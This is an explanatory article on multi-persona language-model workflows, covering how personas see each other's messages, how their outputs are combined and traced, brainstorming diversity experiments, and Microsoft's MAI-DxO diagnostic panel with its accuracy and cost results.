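# Multi-persona language-model workflows: how the roles are combined and how the answer can be traced

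## What a multi-persona workflow is

A multi-persona workflow is a program that calls a large language model several times, each time with a different role in its instructions, and turns the resulting texts into one answer. The roles are mostly jobs or attitudes, such as lawyer, planner, or critic. A persona is one of these calls together with its role. Research papers usually call a persona an "agent" and the workflow a "multi-agent system", although "agent" also covers programs that act through tools and have no assigned role.

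Developers build these workflows because they expect different roles to raise different considerations, or because they want one step to check another. The answer then has several contributors, so someone who receives it may want to know which persona supplied a claim, whether another persona objected, and who takes responsibility for the result. How much of this they can find out depends on what each persona reads before it writes and how the program produces one answer from their texts.

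### One model, several roles

Role prompting means writing a role into the instructions given to a model before the task. A sample program in Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building such workflows, sets up three personas to advise on the launch of an electric bicycle. The instructions for one begin "You're a cautious legal/compliance reviewer"; the other two describe a market researcher and a marketing strategist. All three use the same model, so the legal persona has no legal training that the other two lack. Whether the role improves its answers has to be tested by experiment.

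Most workflows work this way, according to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), which defines a persona by three things: a base model, a role prompt and a set of tools. The paper writes the message at step $t$ as

$$m_t \sim b(\,\cdot \mid p_i, h_{t-1})$$

where $b$ is the model, $p_i$ the role prompt of the persona whose turn it is, and $h_{t-1}$ the history, meaning the task and everything the personas have written so far. The sign $\sim$ stands for a random draw: a model picks its words from a probability distribution, so two identical calls can give different texts. Many workflows withhold part of the history from some personas. To cover those, the formula needs the task $x$ and the visible messages $V_{i,t}$ as separate inputs:

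$$m_{i,t} \sim b(\,\cdot \mid x, p_i, V_{i,t})$$

With the model, the task and the role prompts held fixed, the arrangement of personas can affect a persona's text only through $V$.

The same paper considers multi-agent workflows in which every persona uses the same model. It proves that a single conversation, in which the program swaps the role prompt before each turn, produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate model instances would, under three conditions. Tools must behave deterministically, the choice of next speaker must depend only on the visible history and tool results, and both versions must decode deterministically or share their randomness. The result follows because both versions then give the model the same input at every step. In the paper's tests on seven benchmarks, one model playing all the parts performed about as well as the separate instances.

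In a running conversation, each role's input includes what the earlier roles wrote. If a designer wants the statistician to answer independently of the lawyer, the program has to leave the lawyer's opinion out of the statistician's input, whether it uses one model or three.

### Who reads what

Suppose a hospital wants to publish a data set of patient records for outside researchers and consults three personas: a lawyer, a statistician and an ethicist.

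With **independent answers**, no persona reads another's text, so $V$ is empty. The lawyer persona writes that the hospital may publish once it has removed names and made researchers sign a data-use agreement. The statistician persona warns that postcode, birth date and a rare diagnosis together identify individual patients, and recommends coarser categories. The ethicist persona asks whether the patients ever agreed to publication. The three opinions take three calls. The lawyer persona never reads the statistician's warning, which matters to the legal question because privacy law may still protect records that identify people.

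A **sequential hand-off** passes the work from one persona to the next, here from lawyer to statistician to ethicist. It also takes three calls. By default, in Microsoft's sequential mode, each persona receives the previous one's whole conversation, so the ethicist sees the hospital's question and both earlier opinions. A developer can change this setting to pass on only the previous response. The ethicist then sees the hospital's question and the data-use agreement only if the statistician's response includes them. Under either setting, the lawyer persona writes first and doesn't see the later opinions.

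In a **group discussion**, every persona reads the messages so far and may write again in later rounds. If the personas speak in turn, each one reads the same messages in the first round as it would in a hand-off with the full conversation. In the second round, the lawyer persona reads the warning about rare diagnoses and can revise its opinion, which it could not do in a hand-off. Three rounds with three personas take nine calls.

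| Arrangement | What the ethicist reads before first answering | Persona calls | Earlier messages read, all calls together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | The hospital's question | 3 | 0 |
| Hand-off, last response only | The statistician's opinion | 3 | 2 |
| Hand-off, full conversation | The question and both opinions | 3 | 3 |
| Group discussion, three rounds | The question and both opinions | 9 | 36 |

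The last column counts one reading each time a call's input includes an earlier message, even one from the same persona. In the discussion, the second call includes one earlier message, the third includes two, and so on up to eight for the ninth, for a total of 36 readings. Model providers generally charge for input text as well as output text, so tripling the number of calls can much more than triple the cost. If another model call picks each speaker, as some group modes allow, the nine calls become about eighteen.

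### The frameworks of 2023 and their successors

Four frameworks from 2023 gave the pattern its present form. CAMEL had two role-prompted models converse, one giving instructions as the user and the other carrying them out as the assistant. ChatDev gave models the roles of staff at a small software company and had them design, code and test a program. MetaGPT also divided software work among roles, but tied them to written procedures. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) gives the example of a manager persona that defines requirements and a programmer persona that has to implement them. Microsoft's AutoGen was less prescriptive, letting developers give each agent its own persona, tools or sources of knowledge and have the agents converse over several turns.

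Agent Framework takes its modes from AutoGen, according to the developer's guide *Introduction to Microsoft Agent Framework*. Microsoft lists five modes, and in *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) it declared all five stable in July 2026 for both programming platforms that the toolkit supports. Concurrent mode produces independent answers, sequential mode is a hand-off down a fixed line, and group chat is a group discussion. In the mode Microsoft calls "handoff", the agents instead transfer control to one another as the context requires. In the fifth, "magentic", a manager model draws up a plan and assigns the work. These last two modes don't fix the order of personas in advance, so only a record of the run can show which persona read what.

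Diagrams of such systems can mislead readers about what each persona sees, because they usually show only who talks to whom. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, classify systems by who talks to whom: independent systems collect isolated outputs, decentralized ones let agents exchange messages directly, centralized ones route messages through an orchestrator, and hybrids mix the last two. Microsoft's group chat is centralized, with the orchestrator at the centre of a star, but after every turn the orchestrator broadcasts the response to all the other personas, and Microsoft states that each of them sees the full conversation history. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) notes more generally that a sparse star may still expose shared information to every agent. Its experiments on network shape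 therefore allow no shared state and let agents communicate only with their direct neighbours.

The discussion formats in MALLM, an open-source research framework from the University of Göttingen, specify turn order and visibility separately. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first four formats below, and Kaesberg adds the fifth.

| Format | What a persona reads | Nearest arrangement |
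|---|---|---|
| Memory | Every message so far | Group discussion |
| Relay | Only the previous persona's message | Sequential hand-off, repeated in rounds |
| Report | Only its own exchange with a moderator, who reads everything | Independent answers with a central reader |
| Debate | Its debating partner's messages; the moderator receives the reasoning afterwards | Group discussion with a moderator outside it |
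| Collective refinement | Nothing at first, then all the others' answers at once in each round | Independent answers, then group discussion |

The report format is also a star, but its visibility is the reverse of that in Microsoft's group chat. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps of reasoning, Becker and colleagues report accuracies between 60.8 and 62.9 per cent for the first four formats. The standard deviations of one to three points are too large to rank them. Visibility did affect speed, with personas agreeing after 1.75 turns on average in the memory format and 2.61 in relay. A yes-or-no test would hardly detect the kind of loss that matters to the hospital, such as a condition or reason dropping out while the verdict stays the same.

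### From several texts to one answer

The compiling step turns the personas' texts into the answer the user receives. Some workflows leave it out. Microsoft's concurrent mode, for example, returns one message per participant by default, and the reader has to reconcile them. Most workflows include the step and carry it out in one of four ways.

A vote needs a set of options. The hospital might offer "publish", "publish after changes" and "do not publish". If the lawyer and the statistician choose the second option and the ethicist the third, the answer is to publish after changes. The vote discards the reasons and the losing position. The result also doesn't show that the two winning voters had different changes in mind, one a contract and the other coarser categories. Personas can name one favourite, approve several answers, rank them all or, in MALLM, spread up to 25 points among them. In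 Kaesberg's set-up, the personas vote after three rounds of discussion and a final solution from each, so the hospital's three advisers would need fifteen calls (nine to discuss, three to write solutions and three to vote). If the vote is tied, they go back for another round. If the ties last until the round limit, the program takes the solution of the persona listed first.

Selection keeps one draft unchanged. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) describes a critic, either a prompted model or a human, that chooses among the drafts. Selection is the easiest of the four methods to trace because the chosen draft has a known author. However, it discards everything in the other drafts, including their good points. If the critic chooses the statistician's draft, for example, the final answer omits the data-use agreement.

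Blending combines several texts into a new one, usually with one more model call. In Microsoft's example, a summarizer receives the final message from each of the three bicycle advisers, labelled with the adviser's name, and must produce a summary of under 200 words. The sample summary omits the names. It includes a forecast of roughly 10 per cent annual market growth through 2030, but a reader cannot tell from it whether that figure came from the researcher persona, the marketer or the summarizer. Blending can keep something from every persona, but it removes the record of who contributed what and may also leave out disagreements.

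The remaining way is to use the last speaker's text as the answer, which needs no extra model call. Microsoft's sequential mode does this by default, but the output can omit what the user requested. In Microsoft's own example, the user asks for an advertising line for an electric bicycle. A writer persona composes one, and a reviewer persona comments that it is clear and friendly but could be a little shorter. The workflow returns only this comment, unless the developer has the program output the earlier texts as well.

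The names that frameworks give to these steps may not match what the program does. MALLM's "judge" may either choose a solution (selection) or write a new one (blending). "Consensus" in MALLM is mainly a rule for when to stop. Kaesberg explains that once enough personas have agreed, the program instructs the last of them to solve the task from the latest messages, so the "consensus" answer is the last speaker's text.

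### What passes between the steps

An intermediate output is any text that one persona writes and another step reads. The fullest form is the transcript, which contains every message verbatim with the speaker's name. Transcripts can grow longer than a model can read at once. Microsoft (2026) lists the usual remedies: drop the oldest messages, keep only the most recent turns, replace older messages with a model-written summary, or shorten the records of tool use. Each remedy changes $V$ without changing the diagram of the workflow. For example, if the hospital's discussion used a window of six messages, the model writing the ethicist's third contribution would no longer receive the opening opinions of the lawyer and the statistician.

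Every summary loses some information. Kim and colleagues regard this loss as unavoidable when work is divided, since each agent has to compress its information into messages to the others. But Becker cites earlier work in which models did better with a summary of a long discussion than with the discussion itself. Passing on a summary can therefore make the answer more accurate but harder to trace, unless the program also saves the full text.

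A structured record has fixed fields for the things that a prose summary tends to drop. *Group Chat Orchestration* (2026), a practitioner's guide to Agent Framework, builds a panel of four reviewer personas and a chair to decide whether to accept a business customer. The chair must finish with a record of the recommendation, confidence level, conditions, unresolved questions and each reviewer's position. In the printed example, the chair recommends approval with conditions, and the record still shows that the compliance reviewer wanted a manual review. Such a record is much better than a prose summary, but the chair fills in the fields, and the example has entries for only two of the four reviewers. Readers need the transcript to check what the chair wrote about each reviewer's position.

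### Tracing a result and answering for it

For a multi-persona workflow to be accountable, someone must be able to trace a result to its grounds and to the step that produced it, and a person must be responsible for the result.

The first part needs a trace, a saved record of every call with its inputs and outputs. MALLM logs each message, each vote and the configuration of the run. The program in *Group Chat Orchestration* stores every message with its speaker and sequence number, and a rerun creates a new record that links to the old one. Such logs show how the workflow ran, including what each persona read and wrote, but not why the model wrote it. Becker claims more for discussion logs, counting them among the benefits of multi-agent systems as a way into the black box of a language model. How much an investigator can learn from a trace depends on how the roles are arranged. An independent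 answer comes from one role prompt and one question. In a hand-off, the investigator can read back through the calls to find where a condition was dropped. From the second round of a discussion, every message has all the earlier ones among its inputs, so even a complete trace may not show which of them changed the lawyer persona's opinion.

A trace does not make anyone accountable for the answer. A lawyer persona holds no licence, and the hospital's board cannot call it in to explain itself. The guide advises against group chat where developers cannot name "a clear final decision owner". This is sound advice, but the owner in the guide's own example is the chair, which is another model call. Microsoft's Agent Framework can involve a person, since its sequential mode can pause for outside input before a sensitive tool call or after a chosen persona has responded. However, the sample code for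 these pauses approves every request automatically. If the hospital's developers copied it unchanged, their trace would show an approval for releasing the patient data that no member of staff had given.

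## Two personas brainstorming apart, together, and apart then together

Brainstorming shows more directly than most tasks how the text personas read affects their output, because their ideas don't have to be combined into one answer. In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025) at Meta's Reality Labs had two personas post ideas on an electronic whiteboard and varied whether each could read the other's notes. They report results for one question, "How can new technology improve training new medical professionals?", and ran the main comparison on one model, GPT-4.1.

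The study compared four pairs of personas. Two pairs mixed medicine with engineering: a doctor with a virtual-reality (VR) engineer, and a dentist with an iOS (iPhone software) engineer. The third paired a doctor with a nurse, whose expertise is similar, and the fourth paired two generalists as the control.

### The history filter

The program runs each session as a loop. It checks whether the current phase has used up its turns, loads every note written so far and picks the next persona, alternating between the two. A history filter then selects the notes that go into that persona's prompt. The persona writes one idea, and the program saves it, posts it on the whiteboard and adds one to the turn count.

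The filter gives each persona only its own earlier notes when the two work apart, and the whole dialogue when they work together. Both arrangements last 30 turns, so each persona writes 15 ideas. The third arrangement starts with 10 turns apart, five for each persona. The program then switches to the full history for 20 turns together, ten for each. The persona that writes turn 11 therefore receives its partner's first five notes all at once.

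| Arrangement | Turns | Earlier notes read at the last turn | Earlier notes read, all turns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 30 | 14 | 210 |
| Together | 30 | 29 | 435 |
| Apart, then together | 10 + 20 | 29 | 410 |

The instructions in the prompt change along with the filter, calling for independent ideas in one phase and discussion in the other. A persona may therefore build on its partner's notes because it can read them, because it was told to discuss, or both. To separate the two causes, the experiment would need a condition with the full history and the instructions for independent work.

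### Telling the two personas' ideas apart

Straub and colleagues converted each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model makes similar for texts with similar meanings. They then grouped the notes with k-means, a standard clustering method, and used a score called cluster purity to measure how well the clusters matched the two personas. The usual definition assigns each cluster to the persona that wrote most of its notes. Purity is then the share of all notes that are in a cluster assigned to the persona that wrote them. If both personas write the same number of notes, purity ranges from 0.5, when the clusters do not separate the personas at all, to 1.

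| Pair | Apart | Together | Apart, then together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor and nurse | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Doctor and VR engineer | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Dentist and iOS engineer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The choice of personas affected the scores more than the arrangement did. Both mixed pairs scored higher than the generalists and the medical pair in every column. Straub and colleagues also conclude that working apart consistently gave the highest purity, but their figures support this only for the mixed pairs. The doctor and nurse scored lowest when apart, and the generalists' score did not change. Some of the changes are also small. With 30 notes, the fall from 0.74 to 0.70 is a difference of about one note, and the dentist and iOS engineer's fall from 0.80 to 0.67 is a difference of four.

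High purity can also come from vocabulary, because wording can strongly affect embeddings. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, while a model's descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. A doctor persona and an engineer persona could propose the same device in different jargon and end up in different clusters.

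### Measuring spread with entropy

Purity measures how different the two writers are from each other, so two personas that each repeated a single idea 15 times could score a perfect 1. To measure how widely the ideas range, Straub and colleagues sorted them into themes and calculated the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of ideas that fall under theme $k$. Suppose a persona writes eight notes: four about simulation, two about touch feedback, one about telemedicine and one about wearable sensors. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2, −3 and −3. The entropy is

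$$H = \tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac18\cdot 3+\tfrac18\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits.}$$

Two notes on each of the four themes would give 2 bits, the maximum, and eight notes on one theme would give 0. The measure does not capture differences within a theme, so eight quite different simulation projects would also score 0.

The paper gives entropies for each persona separately. Someone reading the whiteboard sees both personas' notes, so the pooled rows below show the entropy of the two sets of published theme counts added together, calculated with the same formula.

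| Writer | Apart | Together | Apart, then together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.41 | 2.46 | 2.52 |
| VR engineer | 2.62 | 2.59 | 2.33 |
| Doctor and VR engineer, pooled | 2.75 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| Generalist 1 | 3.16 | 2.79 | 2.74 |
| Generalist 2 | 2.73 | 3.18 | 3.01 |
| Two generalists, pooled | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.08 |

No arrangement consistently widened the spread. From the first column to the last, the doctor's entropy rose while the engineer's fell, and the two generalists' entropies also moved in opposite directions. The generalists have higher entropy than the experts, which Straub and colleagues interpret as broad but shallow exploration. But part of the gap comes from the list of themes, because the generalists' ideas were sorted into ten themes and the experts' into eight, so the maximum entropy was 3.32 bits for the generalists and 3.00 for the experts.

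The generalists also give a rough idea of how much these numbers vary by chance. Neither has a speciality, and when apart neither reads the other's notes, yet their entropies differ by 0.43 bits, which is more than the doctor's or the engineer's entropy changes between any two arrangements.

### How many sessions, and what larger experiments found

Straub and colleagues do not state how many sessions they ran per condition, and they report no significance tests. The theme counts add up to between 29 and 37 per condition, which suggests one session each. The counts also don't exactly match the design, since the two-phase condition has 12 entries for the doctor and 25 for the engineer, although each persona had 15 turns. The researchers repeated the experiment with models from Meta, Anthropic and Google and say the trends held. But their published comparison lists only the leading themes from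 personas working apart, so readers can't check whether the arrangement had the same effect on other models.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Groups of personas discussed a research topic, and then an editor persona or the group wrote one proposal. Each setting produced 1,000 proposals, from 50 sessions on each of 20 topics. One setting used the nominal group technique, a method from human group work in which everyone writes alone before the discussion. These groups started with more diverse ideas than groups that talked from the beginning. This supports letting personas write apart first, although the advantage was clearest early in the session.

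Chen and colleagues' results for expert roles seem to conflict with Meta's. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which applies entropy to the similarities between texts to calculate an effective number of distinct ideas and doesn't require a list of themes. Groups of experts from different fields scored lowest, at 4.65, and groups of early-career researchers scored highest, at 8.08. In neuroscience, the experts kept recombining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use in their proposals.

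Both results can be right because the two experiments measure different kinds of spread. The Meta experiment measured how far apart two personas' notes were within a session. The Vendi scores measure the diversity of finished proposals across many sessions, and experts who bring different material to every discussion can still arrive at the same compromise each time. Chen and colleagues found that ideas spread out during a session while the pool of proposals narrowed. They attribute the narrowing to a combination of expertise and hierarchy. That explanation is less certain than the low score itself, because groups led by a senior expert had the second-highest diversity, at 6.93, ahead of groups with no roles, at 5.57.

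Deng and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two kinds of spread. They ran 99 simulated sessions per condition, each producing ten ideas for fitness products. In each session the model read only its own earlier ideas, as Meta's personas did when apart. They labelled every idea by industry context, psychological need and product form, and counted the distinct combinations. GPT-4o without a persona covered 89 combinations. With personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs it covered 164, and with randomly chosen ordinary people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, it covered 208. A group of 99 human participants also covered 208.

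Within a session, the ordinary personas had the opposite effect. Each further idea added 0.88 new categories on average, compared with 1.02 without a persona, a statistically significant difference. Even when a persona can't see its partner's notes, its role and its own earlier ideas therefore still influence what it writes next. The rate with ordinary personas rose to 1.07 when the model first drafted ten short titles, revised them to be more distinct and only then wrote out the ideas.

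Such measures may matter more with newer models. In groups of ten sessions without personas, the first ideas covered 8.71 categories with GPT-4o and 4.22 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.29.

### Spread and quality

Straub and colleagues had GPT-5 grade each idea from 0 to 10 for novelty and depth, using four grader personas: a generalist, a user-experience researcher, a doctor and a VR engineer. Ideas from the brainstorming pair of a doctor and a VR engineer scored higher on both than ideas from the generalists, and working apart and then together gave the best results overall. For the expert pair, this top-scoring arrangement also produced the narrowest range of themes, as measured by pooled entropy.

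However, the grading favours the mixed pair. The instructions describe a novelty score of 6 to 8 as "distinct or cross-domain", which rewards an idea for combining fields. Two of the four graders also have the same professions as the writers. No human graded the ideas, and the rubric has no separate score for whether an idea would improve medical training.

Chen and colleagues also found that their interdisciplinary groups produced the least diverse proposals but the highest overall quality, at 8.50 out of 10, against 7.88 for the early-career groups. The early-career groups' proposals scored higher for workability, at 7.95 against about 6.4 for groups with senior members. These scores also came from a model, DeepSeek-V3, which had written the proposals itself. Five doctoral students checked the diversity measure, but nobody checked the quality scores.

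### Who wrote a note, and where the idea came from

On Meta's whiteboard, each persona has its own colour. In the printed example, the doctor's notes are blue and the VR engineer's are pink. When the personas work together after a phase apart, the notes they write are purple. A blue or pink note therefore shows which persona wrote it and that this persona had read only its own earlier notes. A purple note shows that its writer had access to both personas' earlier notes, but not which persona wrote it.

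The colour makes joint notes look more collaborative than they are, since one persona writes each note in a single call. The program's database records which persona produced each action and note, so an investigator can identify the writer. The origin of an idea is harder to establish. One of the doctor's notes in the example proposes using biometric readings from VR headsets to trigger guidance during a simulation, and an investigator can't tell from the database whether one of the engineer's notes prompted it.

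Some designers prefer to hide who wrote each idea. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites evidence that people who work alone first and then as a group can outperform those who brainstorm together throughout. For human teams, it proposes that participants develop ideas privately with a model and submit them to a pool, where the model removes signs of who wrote them before the group talks. This keeps junior members' ideas from being judged by rank. The ideas can still be traced if the program hides the names on screen but keeps them in its records.

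### Twenty people and their AI colleagues

In *Towards AI as Colleagues*, unlike in these experiments, people worked with the personas. Quan, Albassam and colleagues (2026) tested a system called MultiColleagues with 20 students and early-career professionals. Each participant chose a problem and worked on it for about ten minutes with MultiColleagues and about ten with ChatGPT, with the order balanced across participants. Both systems used GPT-4o. In MultiColleagues, participants picked several personas by occupation, four on average. Each persona first drafted its own response, and the program then chose which persona spoke next in a shared conversation. Participants could join in, call a facilitator persona or switch the group from exploring ideas to narrowing them down.

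On a seven-point scale, participants rated the quality and novelty of their results at 5.95 with MultiColleagues and 4.97 with ChatGPT, a significant difference. GPT-5 rated the originality of the conversations at 3.78 out of five with MultiColleagues and 3.59 with ChatGPT, a difference that was not significant. Participants also wrote about twice as many words with MultiColleagues (105 versus 51), and may have valued the results more because they had contributed more. The study's design does not isolate the effect of the personas, because MultiColleagues also had the facilitator, the two modes and shorter messages. Some participants preferred ChatGPT for concrete, finished plans.

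In interviews, participants said that separate speakers helped them remember ideas and follow them up. One said that when they wanted to go deeper, "I clearly know which one to talk to". Named speakers made it easier to direct a question but provided no evidence for the answer. Some participants found replies generic when they showed no basis for their claims, and Quan and colleagues recommend adding sources and short justifications. The researchers also saw participants treat confident answers as knowledgeable even when the question was too vague or difficult to justify a confident answer.

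## Five physician roles played by one model

A diagnosis, unlike a brainstormed idea, can usually be checked against a correct answer, so researchers can measure whether a panel of roles gets more cases right. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft AI's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays five doctors who discuss what to do next. It solved about 80 per cent of difficult cases in a simulation, while practising physicians solved 20 per cent. However, the same model solved almost as many without the panel, and the panel's clearest effect was to lower the cost of testing.

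### How the benchmark reveals a case

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly prints difficult cases for doctors to learn from. Nori and colleagues turned 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 into a benchmark called SDBench. While a journal article lays out the findings, the solver in SDBench, whether a physician or a program, starts with two or three sentences and has to obtain the rest. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, which antimicrobial drugs have not relieved.

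At each turn the solver can ask questions, order tests or end the case by committing to a diagnosis. A second model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the solver asks for. For example, the solver must order a complete blood count by name because "blood work" is too vague. The Gatekeeper reports results but doesn't interpret them.

Solvers often request tests that the published case never mentions. In early trials, the Gatekeeper answered these requests with "Not Available", which hinted that the solver was on the wrong track. It now invents a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't mark it as invented. Since the Gatekeeper's file includes the final diagnosis, an invented result could reveal it. Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses for such leaks, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

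A third model, the Judge, grades each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the solver has identified the core disease and the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five of them, mostly because they found it too strict.

The benchmark also estimates the medical cost of each diagnosis. A visit to the doctor costs $300 and covers all questions until the next test order. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. These estimates exclude the cost of running the model, which was about 15 cents per case.

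### What each role does

| Role | Duty |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keep a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and update their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Pick up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Argue against the favourite, point out contradictory evidence and propose tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Replace expensive tests with cheaper equivalents and veto costly ones that would reveal little |
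| Dr. Checklist | Silently check that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent |

The panel deliberates and then agrees on one of the three actions. It diagnoses only once its certainty passes a threshold, which Nori and colleagues do not quantify. Otherwise it asks up to five questions or orders up to three tests. In one version, a budget tracker estimates the price of each proposed test and the running total, and the panel can then cancel tests.

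The five roles resemble a group discussion, but they may not be five separate model calls. Nori and colleagues describe the budget tracker as its own call but don't specify how many calls the roles take. In the transcript they print, one message contains several doctors' lines.

In that transcript, the panel considered a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, whose scans showed thickened tissue around her heart and major blood vessels. The panel asked 15 questions in three rounds, then ranked IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory condition, ahead of Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare disorder in which immune cells build up in the tissues) and lymphoma. It proposed a blood test for IgG4. In the panel's message, Dr. Test-Chooser added some cheap blood tests, Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, and Dr. Stewardship approved the order.

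The IgG4 level was normal. In its next message, the panel ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first and ordered a biopsy, leg X-rays and a genetic test. The results all supported that diagnosis. After the panel gave it, the program sent a standard prompt that began "Are you quite sure about your diagnosis?" The panel repeated its diagnosis, which was correct.

### Accuracy and cost

Nori and colleagues ran the panel mainly on o3, an OpenAI model.

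| Solver | Cases | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o without the panel | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 without the panel | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel and a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They questioned the Gatekeeper through a text chat with no time limit and averaged 11.8 minutes per case. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information, because they might have found the published cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, doctors look things up, ask colleagues and refer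 hard cases to specialists. The physicians' score therefore measures how generalists perform alone and from memory on cases that a journal selected for their difficulty.

The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, but this did not put them at a disadvantage, since the models generally did better on those cases than on the full set. The panel solved 83.9 per cent of the 56 cases in one test.

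Without a budget, the panel solved ten more of the 304 cases than o3 did alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average cost fell by 40 per cent, a statistically significant reduction. Running several panels in parallel and having another panel choose the final diagnosis significantly improved accuracy. Weaker models gained more from the panel, and the average gain in accuracy across models was 11 percentage points. The gain without a budget was significant for every model tested except o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model.

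The saving is hard to interpret because o3 without the panel spent $7,850 under a prompt that did not mention cost. The prompt told it to order tests, ask questions and "make sure to ask for enough" of both to reach a diagnosis.

### The tests of 2026

In October 2026 *Science* published a peer-reviewed study of the system, this time allowing the physicians to consult reference materials. They solved 36.1 per cent of the journal cases, against 83.2 per cent for MAI-DxO, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The physicians' higher score than in the first comparison fits the objection that they had been handicapped, although the two studies may have differed in other ways. The physicians still worked alone, and the comparison left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases.

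The study also used 325 emergency department cases, which are closer to ordinary hospital work. MAI-DxO solved 80.3 per cent of them and the physicians 46.8 per cent. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that the panel did not significantly improve accuracy or cost on these cases compared with the model alone. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was about 85 per cent with or without the panel, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

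The panel helped on the journal cases, by amounts that varied widely between models. GPT-5 alone solved 78.9 per cent at about $8,400 per case, and the panel raised its score by about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, rose from 46.4 to nearly 69 per cent, and GPT-5.5 rose from 72 to almost 87 per cent.

Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that a Microsoft spokesman attributed the small gains to accuracy approaching a theoretical ceiling. This can only be part of the explanation. GPT-5 with the panel reached about 83 per cent, and GPT-5.5 then did better on the same cases, so GPT-5 had not hit the benchmark's limit. Oddly, the newer GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 when neither used the panel, possibly because the short prompt brought out less of what GPT-5.5 could do. If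 so, better instructions might have produced some of its 15-point gain without any roles.

A model can outperform physicians without a panel. At Beth Israel hospital in Boston, researchers gave an AI model the electronic records of real emergency patients, with only the information doctors had at the time. The model outperformed two experienced physicians overall, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Microsoft plans its own study with the same hospital, in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their standard treatment.

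### What the roles add

Nori and colleagues do not remove the roles one at a time. Their variants restrict the panel's actions, add a budget or run several panels at once, but all keep the same underlying structure. O3 with the panel therefore differs from o3 without it in several ways, any of which could explain the gains.

One explanation is that the panel uses more computation. It writes out three hypotheses, an objection and a cost check before each decision, while a model without the panel simply orders a test. The version with several panels supports this explanation, since it solved 11 more cases than a single panel with the same roles. But it also ordered more tests, so it had more evidence as well as more computation.

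The cost rule is another factor. The budget tracker is not one of the doctors, but the version that used it cost about half as much as the panel without a budget and solved only six fewer cases. On the 56 most recent cases, limiting the panel to one request at a time lowered the average cost from $5,084 to $3,991 without changing its accuracy. The roles were the same throughout. A developer could add a price list or a limit on requests to a prompt without assigning any doctor roles.

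The third is the checklist. The duties in the table and the final prompt to reconsider are good advice for any diagnostician. Nori and colleagues read cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed, and found that the panel more often looked for evidence against its first idea. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel considered poisoning within the hospital in its first round, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

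This example shows the value of asking a cheap question early, but not that the question had to come from a character called Dr. Hypothesis. To test whether the characters matter, researchers could give o3 the same five duties as a plain list, with the same limits and final prompt, and let it write as much text. If it did as well as the panel, the names would be unnecessary.

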